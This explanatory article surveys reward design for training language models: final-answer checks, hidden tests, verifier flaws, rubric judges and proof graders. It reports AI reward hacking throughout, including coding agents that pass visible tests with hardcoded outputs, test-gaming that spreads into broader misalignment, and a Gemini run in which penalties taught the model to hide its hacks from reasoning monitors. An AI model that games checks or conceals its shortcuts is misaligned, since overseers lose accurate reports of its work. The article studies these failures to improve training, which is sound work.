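*What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that on-policy distillation requires a competent teacher rather than successes by the student, which makes it attractive for tasks the student almost never completes. But somebody still has to produce the teacher, and a student that only copies it has no signal for surpassing it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that the two models must reason in compatible ways and that the teacher must have abilities the student's earlier training didn't cover, so a higher benchmark score alone is not enough.

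Teachers can also be unreliable at scoring text they wouldn't have written, so *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats their scores as a reward whose reliability developers need to check on the student's own attempts. The problem is worse for agents, because an action that looks sensible may turn out twenty turns later to have led nowhere. *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026) found that a teacher can sometimes finish a task from the student's position and still score the student's actions badly. It proposes letting the teacher take over where the two models' reasoning diverges most, finish the task, and use that ending to rescore the student's actions. The teacher then learns to give those better-informed scores without seeing the ending.

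## Right answers reached by wrong methods

The comparisons that favoured final-answer rewards measured only final answers, so they could not detect right answers reached by faulty reasoning, or programs that pass their tests without doing what they were meant to do. Uesato and colleagues had already found in 2022 that 19.8 per cent of the right answers from a policy trained only on final answers contained faulty steps. Newer measurements suggest the problem is larger in code than in mathematics and physics.

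### How a wrong derivation earns full reward

Striking out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, when the right answer is 1/3. An answer check on the first fraction gives this trick the same reward as dividing the numerator and denominator by 16, and GRPO then makes every token of the solution more likely.

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same fraction as an example in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by rewarding correct final answers, and four annotators then sorted the flaws in the reasoning behind its right answers into six kinds.

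| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Strikes out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
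| Unproved assumption | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which is true in this problem | 18 |
| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x | 15 |

These flaws differ a lot in seriousness. A teacher might take off one mark for the unchecked division and give no marks for the fraction.

Miracle steps seem to come from answers the model can produce without reasoning. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and looked at its 64 most likely answers. For problems where it had used a miracle step, the right answer was among them 83 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for problems where its solution had other flaws. They suspect that the model memorised many of these answers in pretraining. If so, the reward trains it to write some working and then give the memorised answer.

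### How often it happens

Mang and colleagues also tested stronger models on 32 questions that their own model had answered correctly only through bad reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was bad in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. These rates are not typical, because the team chose questions that had already produced this failure.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of the usual rate. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write solutions in numbered steps to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 154 reached the right answer, and 24 of those (16 per cent) contained a false statement. A false statement counted even if the model made it while exploring an idea it later dropped, so some of the 24 may still contain a valid argument.

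The count of 24 is uncertain. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, two language models labelled all of them through a debate, and the two sets of labels agreed only 79 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error. The lead author settled 16 of the 24 cases. The developers of the tested models haven't published how they rewarded them, so the result describes strong models of 2026 and can't be attributed to any one kind of reward.

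Yeadon and colleagues also found that 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely had a reference answer that was wrong or physically impossible. Training on such an answer key would penalise sound solutions to those questions.

### Why answer checks still favour sound reasoning

The trick with the fractions would not survive long in training. Apart from trivial cases like 11/11, it works on only four fractions with two-digit numbers, so on a varied set of problems it would nearly always fail. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem about GRPO. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average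 advantages are:

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Training favours sound reasoning on average whenever the success rate of sound attempts, α, is higher than that of unsound attempts, β. For example, if 30 per cent of attempts are sound, and sound attempts succeed 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 20 per cent, the average advantage is about +1.00 for sound attempts and −0.43 for unsound ones.

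The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that α, the success rate of sound attempts, is larger than β, the success rate of unsound ones. The difference can be small. On an easy problem, sound attempts might succeed 98 per cent of the time and unsound ones 90 per cent. The advantages then shrink to +0.21 for sound attempts and −0.09 for unsound ones, and in about 28 per cent of groups of 16 every attempt succeeds, so the policy learns nothing from those groups. Memorised answers also narrow the gap between α and β, because the model gets them right whatever it writes beforehand. Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce bad reasoning when their assumption doesn't hold.

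Their measurements are consistent with this. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on final answers, and counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were right. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning several times per attempt, and the team checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams for any number of attempts up to 1,024. When only the answer has to be right, the base model catches up as the number of attempts grows, which Yue and colleagues had taken as a sign that training adds no new ability. Some of the correct answers that let the base model catch up evidently came from wrong reasoning.

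This doesn't settle the argument with Yue and colleagues, who had read solutions to hard GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in the base model nearly every time. Wen and colleagues also saw little difference between the two models on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and no improvement on a benchmark with many physics problems.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves and tracked how the reasoning changed. The share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose steadily. After 180 steps, nearly all the answers to the easier training problems were right, so almost no wrong answers were left for the answer check to catch. A substantial fraction of the responses to those problems still contained flawed reasoning.

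Final-answer rewards therefore still work well for developers who want right answers to mathematics problems, even when the reasoning is unsound. Unsound reasoning is a bigger problem for developers who want explanations a student can trust, or full proofs, which are graded on the argument itself.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

An answer check also can't detect reasoning that contributes nothing to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model used its reasoning by cutting it off at successive points, forcing an answer, and checking how much the probability of the original answer changed. If it hardly changed, the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason. They tested whether a reader could use the reasoning by removing the answer from it and asking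 another model to work the answer out, once with the question and once without. The reasoning passed if both attempts gave the same result.

When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on final answers for 40 kinds of puzzle, its answers came to depend less on its reasoning in 19 of them, and in 17 the reasoning became less sufficient for a reader to work out the answer. In a matrix manipulation task, for instance, accuracy can improve while the written reasoning shrinks to a rough plan with no intermediate results. On the puzzles where both measures ended up very low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

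A small model may be able to learn to solve many of these puzzles without writing out any reasoning. Both measures reliably improved on the puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Long competition problems are probably closer to that group, since few models can solve them in one step.

### Programs that pass their tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that gives the number of days in a month, and the tests check February 2023 (28), February 2024 (29) and April 2025 (30). Here are three programs that pass all of them:

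| Program | Visible tests passed | February 2100 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the full calendar rules | 3 of 3 | 28, right | 31, right |
| Treats every fourth year as a leap year | 3 of 3 | 29, wrong | 31, right |
| Stores the three test answers and returns 30 otherwise | 3 of 3 | 30, wrong | 30, wrong |

All three programs earn the same reward. The second contains an honest mistake, while the third never attempts the task. Two more tests that the programmer can't see are enough to tell them apart.

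*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference in performance between visible and hidden tests on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features, as real use would, but add no requirements beyond the written specification. In the database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test might need both in one query.

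The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but did much worse on the hidden ones. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between the two pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system searched for improvements. Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps, with the 90th percentile rising by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Task size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none reached zero, and giving the agents more time to revise didn't reliably help.

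Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. An agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to make them work together is more like the second calendar program than the third. Some cases were clearly of the third kind, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up stored outputs for the test inputs. The study doesn't report how much of the gap each kind accounts for.

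The study evaluated agents rather than training them, but if the visible tests had been used as the training reward, nearly every attempt would have earned close to full marks. This is a more serious objection to final-answer rewards than the flawed derivations, because here the result itself is wrong and the tests don't detect it. The objection doesn't necessarily favor scoring steps, since a developer could also keep the outcome reward and write hidden tests that combine features. However, training would then push the policy to exploit whatever those tests miss.

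### When training spreads a flaw in the verifier

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes a disagreement among researchers about whether reinforcement learning makes test gaming worse. In some studies from 2026, a verifier could be wrong up to 20 per cent of the time with almost no harm, and the bad programs a trained model wrote were ones its base model already wrote. In others, reinforcement learning amplified gaming even when the earlier training data contained only a trace of it.

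Li and colleagues looked for an explanation using a model small enough for them to compute the probability of every possible answer. It had about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one particular wrong one. The team varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the total number of verifier errors fixed.

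Before reinforcement learning, about 13 per cent of the answers the verifier accepted were wrong. Training cut this share to 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer passed the verifier on only one problem. When a single wrong answer passed on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 per cent after training, with individual runs ranging from 2 to 56 per cent. With GRPO, the share in that case rose by 66 percentage points.

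The difference arises because the problems share one set of parameters. If the verifier accepts "70" on one problem, training makes "70" a little more likely on the others too, but the verifier rejects it there and training makes it less likely again. If the verifier accepts "70" on every problem, nothing counteracts the increase. When the team gave each problem its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared.

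This explanation would reconcile the conflicting studies if the harmless flaws were quirks of individual test suites and the harmful ones were tricks that work everywhere, such as altering the file that holds the tests. Li and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and haven't tested it on a full-sized model. In their set-up, removing the shared wrong answer led to accuracy up to 38 points higher than removing an equal number of scattered wrong answers, so counting a verifier's errors is a poor way to judge it.

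### Misbehaviour beyond the coding tasks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that learns to game coding tests can also become misaligned in other ways. Its researchers trained a model on synthetic documents about reward hacks, then used reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Around the point where successful hacks exceeded 2 per cent of attempts, the model's behaviour began to worsen on all six of the team's misalignment tests, including tests unrelated to passing code checks. For comparison, the team ran the same environments with hacking discouraged.

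Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom report a partial reproduction by a team at the UK AI Security Institute in environments outside any company's production training. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two released models, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone and showed no broader misalignment. It also describes the UK team's effect as inconsistent, with misalignment scores of roughly 4 to 12 per cent in the best cases and large differences between runs.

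Learning to game tests can lead to wider misbehaviour but doesn't always. The synthetic documents may partly explain why the results vary, since they could affect how the model interprets a hack, but the coding environments also differed. Even an occasional effect is a reason not to judge a reward only by the scores it produces, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether the model learned bad habits during training.

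### Rewarding the reasoning directly

One remedy is to have a judge read the reasoning and reward it when it is sound. Mang and colleagues tried this by having a trained model score each whole solution against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that problem. Miracle steps fell by 71 per cent. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one fully valid solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 per cent under final-answer training to 62.6 per cent. The share with at least one right answer also rose, from about 58 to 84 per cent, as inferred from the reported gaps between valid solutions and right answers. Rewarding the reasoning therefore led to right answers on more problems than rewarding the answers did, although the model was small and was given far more attempts than anyone would normally use.

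Yu and colleagues added their two measures to the answer reward, so the policy received more reward when its answer depended on its reasoning and when a reader could follow that reasoning. Both measures improved, and accuracy stayed the same. A little training on good worked examples before reinforcement learning had a similar benefit.

Google accidentally got a much worse result in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while features of solutions associated with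 hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent, every 100 hacks at the start became 126. The model didn't mention about 11 of the first 100 or about 46 of the later 126. Unmentioned hacks would then have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough, because features associated with hacking aren't a count of hacks, but it suggests that the fall of 61 per cent exaggerates how much the model stopped admitting to.

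In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, which might have grown anyway. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Such a penalty also removes some of the evidence people look for when they read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

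### Judging what a model says and what it does

A group of four attempts at a coding task shows how this happens. Each attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests and loses 0.5 if it is penalized for a shortcut. One version penalizes attempts whose reasoning mentions a shortcut, and the other penalizes attempts whose program contains one.

| Attempt | Penalty on the words: reward | Advantage | Penalty on the program: reward | Advantage |
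|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | 1 | +0.90 | 1 | +1.41 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 | −0.30 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.90 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Honest attempt that fails the tests | 0 | −1.51 | 0 | −1.41 |

When the penalty applies to the model's words, the model can avoid it by leaving out the sentence that reveals the shortcut, and the shortcut then earns as much reward as a real solution. The model can't avoid a penalty on the program this way. It has to change the program or find a shortcut that the check on the program misses.

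Judging an agent's actions is safer than judging what it writes about them, but it can still reward useless actions. In Fan and colleagues' control experiment, the household agent earned its step rewards through real actions that got nothing done. However, an action leaves a record that doesn't depend on the model's description of it. If an agent edits a test file, the file has changed whatever the agent wrote about it. Several step rewards for agents, such as PROVER's, rely on what the actions did, so Google's result is much less of a concern for them.

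Mang and colleagues' rubric grades what the model writes, and it seems to have helped. One difference from a penalty for admitting to a shortcut is that a solution loses marks under the rubric if it has no derivation, whereas a model can most easily avoid the penalty by writing less. A model trained with a rubric might still recall the answer first and learn to write a convincing derivation to go with it. Yu and colleagues' truncation test could catch some of these cases, because the answer would already be likely before the derivation began.

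A developer can also leave the private chain of thought unscored and have a judge score the soundness of the solution the model then writes for a reader. This puts less pressure on the model to hide anything in its private reasoning, although habits learned in writing the solution could still carry over. The solution is part of the finished work, as a proof is, so the judge is scoring an outcome, even though it consists of steps.

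## Tasks with no answer key

DeepSeek credits R1's success to hard questions, enough computing power and a reliable verifier. In *DeepSeek-R1*, it predicts that machines trained this way will surpass people on tasks that a verifier can evaluate well, however hard those tasks are for humans. For tasks such as writing, where it couldn't build a reliable verifier, DeepSeek had people help prepare examples for the model to imitate and used reinforcement learning only briefly. It calls scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

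### R1's helpfulness reward

For general requests, DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. An earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the answers in each pair four times in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers about the same length overall, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer answers.

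These precautions did not prevent reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. DeepSeek could detect this decline because code can be tested. If training had only made the policy's essays or advice worse, the reward could have risen in the same way, and no test would have revealed the problem.

The released model did better, probably because DeepSeek used learned rewards only in the last 400 steps. Over the whole final stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its Codeforces rating also rose. But a language model judges ArenaHard, and DeepSeek used the same prompt format to build its preference pairs, so the reward and the test may share some biases. Human votes are better evidence, and a week after its release R1 tied for first place in the style-adjusted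 ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two anonymous answers.

### Proofs by models trained on answers

A mathematical proof has no answer key, but experts mostly agree on whether it is valid. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which has six proof problems worth seven points each. Each model attempted every problem four times, and two experts marked each attempt.

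The original R1, which had solved 79.8 per cent of AIME problems, scored 2.0 points out of 42. A May 2025 update of R1 scored highest, with 12.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, the highest of the models released before the problems became public. Of the 168 attempts by the seven weakest models, only one earned full marks.

USAMO problems are harder than AIME problems, so low scores alone don't show that training on final answers was at fault. The mistakes suggest it more strongly. Models often checked a pattern on a few small cases and then stated it as a general result, which works fairly well when only the final answer is graded. They also boxed answers when the problem didn't ask for it. QwQ correctly derived that all even numbers satisfied a condition, but boxed only the number 2. Petrov and colleagues attribute this habit to training that reads the answer from a box. Nearly all attempts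 presented the problem as solved, but in two attempts o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

The team also gave models a marking scheme and a correct solution and had them mark the proofs. The experts gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points on average, but o3-mini itself gave them 19.5. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it favoured models made by OpenAI, its own developer. Training against a judge like o3-mini would have given a policy little incentive to write better proofs.

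### DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) describes how a DeepSeek team trained a better proof grader and then used it to train a prover. The team collected 17,503 proof problems and had a model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these proofs 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with small gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. The grader then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's errors and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

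A grader could earn this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it invented the errors it listed. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed errors existed and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating. The second model's average rating of the error reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader scored proofs as accurately as before.

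The prover had to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward was:

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its own error report)

The table applies this formula to five cases, assuming that an honest report gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
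| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover receives a reward of 0.24 for reporting that a worthless proof is worthless, and nothing for claiming that it is correct. If every proof is either right or worthless, the prover maximizes its expected reward for a given proof by claiming success only when it estimates that the proof is more likely right than wrong. It can earn more by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

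As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training data. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second model to confirm the errors the grader reported. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, so the scores came from agreement among models trained on expert judgements.

For the hardest competition problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 kept 64 candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed 64 separate checks. Human experts marked the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal score. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human scored 90.

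Passing 64 checks is strong evidence against an error that the grader sometimes detects. If each check has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the error, all 64 miss it about once in 850 cases. But if the grader never detects that kind of error, extra checks don't help, and training can make the error more common.

Models have since become much better at competition proofs. Enterprise DNA reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95 per cent on the 2026 USAMO, as graded by three models. In a test by the software company Cline on the 2026 IMO, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 out of 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41, against a human median of 16. These results show that training can produce models that write excellent proofs, but they don't show what kind of reward the developers used.

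Grading is still difficult, at least when the errors are subtle. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 48 solutions to the 2025 USAMO problems. Two experts gave marks within one point of each other on 85 per cent of the solutions. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts did with each other. Agreement improved when a model had to argue for each possible mark and then judge the arguments. Research mathematics has a less definite standard. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a team that accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws and found some answers borderline.

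### An outcome made of steps

DeepSeekMath-V2's reward can be classified as an outcome reward or a process reward, depending on which property is used to classify it. It is an outcome reward in terms of credit assignment, because the grader gives the whole proof one score. A good lemma in a failed proof therefore gets the same penalty as the false step that invalidated the proof.

DeepSeekMath-V2's score is much closer to human step labels in what it measures. A proof with a false step loses marks even if the theorem is true, so cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 would fail. In this respect, DeepSeekMath-V2 is closer to Ought's idea of judging the work itself than Math-Shepherd is, since Math-Shepherd scores every step only by its chance of leading to a known answer.

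The grader judges only the proof the model submits, so the model is not penalised for false ideas it tries and abandons before writing the proof. This avoids Moonshot's objection to penalising mistakes that a model later repairs. Judging only the proof also means the reward does not directly make the model's private reasoning sound or readable.

### Formal proof in Lean

A proof assistant such as Lean can replace the learned grader with a rule-based check. The policy writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The simplest reward is 1 if the complete proof passes and 0 otherwise.

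This is an outcome reward that certifies every step. In the example with the pens, an attempt with two errors that cancelled out got full marks from the answer key. Lean would reject a formal proof containing either error. Rewarding each step separately would add nothing to the soundness check but could still help with credit assignment. Lean's error messages show where a proof fails, and Ospanov and colleagues cite work that uses such feedback to guide a model's next attempt.

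Petrov and colleagues point out that a strict checker can also reject a mostly correct proof because of a minor slip. If the reward is only 0 or 1, that proof then gets the same reward as nonsense.

The kernel also doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose somebody wants to know whether a whole number n satisfies n² − 10 = 0. None does, because 10 isn't a square. But if the author declares n to be a natural number, Lean's subtraction stops at zero, so 0² − 10 equals 0 and n = 0 is a solution. A policy would earn full reward for proving a statement that nobody meant to pose, just as it can for incorrect code when the tests have a gap. People therefore still have to review the statements, which are usually much shorter than their proofs.

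Lean helps only where people can state success formally, as they can for a theorem and for some properties of software. Nobody has a formal definition of good medical advice or a convincing essay.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

For open-ended requests, developers increasingly have a judge, usually another model, score answers against a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, usually with a reference answer to work from. In one version of their method, the judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is:

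reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

One of their questions concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 units in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. The table applies shortened versions of their criteria, with their training weights, to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 units and explains the caution but shows no calculation. Answer B correctly calculates 780 units and recommends giving the full amount.

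| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 units at first | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | First half only |
| Interprets the base deficit, a blood measurement | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results | 0.7 | No | Yes |
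| Doesn't overlook the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A names the formula and its result but omits the working, so it meets criteria worth 3.6 and earns a reward of 0.68. A strict judge gives answer B 2.0 points, for a reward of 0.38. A lenient judge who accepts half of the fourth criterion gives it 2.7 points, for a reward of 0.51. If answer A had also left out the formula, it would have earned only 0.49, and the lenient judge would have scored B, the dangerous answer, higher. If those two answers were the whole group, GRPO would then give the dangerous one an advantage of +1 and the safe one −1, however small the difference in reward.

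In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating. This version worked best overall when Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. The table shows scores on 1,000 held-out conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
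| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the judge a reference answer accounts for 7.8 points of the 12-point gap between the top and bottom rows. Turning the reference into a rubric adds the other 4.2. As in DeepSeek's experience with R1, a judge does much better when it is given a rough description of a good answer. The rubric's score therefore depends mainly on the reference answer or on the knowledge of whoever wrote the criteria.

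The main evaluation used GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning the judge's weaknesses. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rubric training also raised scores by up to 7 per cent in relative terms compared with training on the judge's overall rating. That gain is smaller but harder to explain by reward hacking, because those questions have an answer key.

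### How policies exploit rubrics

A later team at the same company, Scale AI, measured how much of the improvement was real. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share, by weight, that three leading models all rejected.

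| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. On HealthBench, the medical policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving when training ended.

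Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a multi-part criterion or were only roughly on topic, and they credited answers with claims they never made. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an extreme version, "vacuous credit", in which empty assurances and generic safety advice earn high scores without the required content.

A rubric can leave out something important, and even a perfect judge would not fix that. After a policy had been trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, three leading models compared it with its starting model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they were not. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91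 for conciseness.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics put too much weight on what an answer should contain and too little on what it should avoid. Criteria for what to include made up 90.2 per cent of the weight. This makes sense, because it is easier to list five facts that belong in an answer than every false or irrelevant claim somebody might add. The policy's answers became longer and contained more claims, including more wrong ones. The explanation rests on correlations, and all the judges were models, which may share a bias toward short answers. Still, judges of the same quality reversed their verdict without the rubric, so a higher rubric score is weak evidence of a better answer.

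*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* puts the problem in one line:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The judges' biases listed in this 2026 paper include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that include assurances of their own quality. Averaging several judges' scores reduces noise but doesn't remove a bias the judges share.

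Newer methods try to vary the rubric during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) changes one line of the reward function so that a policy can't easily succeed with a fixed template, and it needs no extra calls to the judge. *EvoRS* (2026) describes other methods that rewrite the criteria in response to the policy's latest answers, though most don't change how the scores are combined. Cost is a reason to reuse criteria instead. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) reports that reusable health criteria avoid much of the expense of expert rubrics without hurting performance. But Gunjal and colleagues found that one generic list for every question worked worse than criteria written for each question.

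### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

If a developer has a reference answer, the judge is optional. The policy writes its reasoning, and the software then measures how probable the policy finds the reference answer as the next piece of text:

reward = π(reference answer | question, reasoning)

For a short answer, the likelihood reward is closely related to an ordinary answer check. If the policy would give the reference answer 30 per cent of the time after a certain piece of reasoning, an exact-match check gives a reward of 1 in 30 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest. The likelihood reward is 0.3 every time, so it has the same average with less noise.

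Long answers are harder to score because there are many good ways to word them. Any one wording of several hundred tokens has a probability of practically zero. A developer can average the token probabilities instead, but then the reward may depend more on wording than on substance.

One reference answer in Gunjal's science data is that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. If this is written as a ten-word sentence and each word counts as one token, only "ethanol" really tests the chemistry. Suppose mistaken reasoning gives "ethanol" a probability of 20 per cent but gives each of the other nine words 95 per cent because its style matches the reference. Its reward, the average probability, is 0.875. Correct reasoning in a different style might give "ethanol" 90 per cent and the other words 85 per cent, for a lower reward of 0.855.

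The score depends on the reference text, so this method still needs an answer key, but it can use one for answers that a program can't compare. The most obvious way to exploit the score is to imitate the reference's style. A policy could also learn to give the reference answer a high probability whatever it writes beforehand, in which case the reward would depend little on the reasoning.

Another option is to learn a reward on tasks with known answers and use it on tasks without them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained a model to estimate h, the chance that a step makes the first fatal mistake. The step's reward is log(1 − h), which is never above zero, so padding a solution with extra steps can't raise its total. For three steps with h of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the estimated chance of a correct solution is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 0.68. The step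 rewards add up to the logarithm of that number, so in effect they divide a learned outcome score among the steps.

Zhang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with this reward worked as well as reinforcement learning that checks final answers. The policy can therefore train on problems without known answers, but training the scorer still required them, because it learned from Math-Shepherd's labels, which are made using known answers. A scorer trained on school mathematics may also be unreliable in other subjects. DeepSeek needed a new grader and new expert marks just to move from numerical answers to proofs.

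### Letting a model judge itself

A model can also supply its own reward. The simplest method rewards whichever answer the model gives most often, which raised one Qwen model's mathematics score almost as much as rewards based on true labels did. The method relies only on what the model has already learned, so it strengthens common mistakes as readily as correct answers. If 9 of 16 attempts agree on a wrong answer and the other 7 are right, GRPO gives each wrong attempt an advantage of +0.88 and each right one −1.13.

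Essays and research plans rarely match word for word, so the model has to judge them. Without training, models judge their own work poorly. Shao and colleagues found that their prover tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when a separate grader easily found flaws. Its self-assessments became useful after they rewarded it for matching the grader's verdict. When the trained prover used its own scores to choose the best of its 32 attempts at each problem, the grader rated its choices well above the average attempt.

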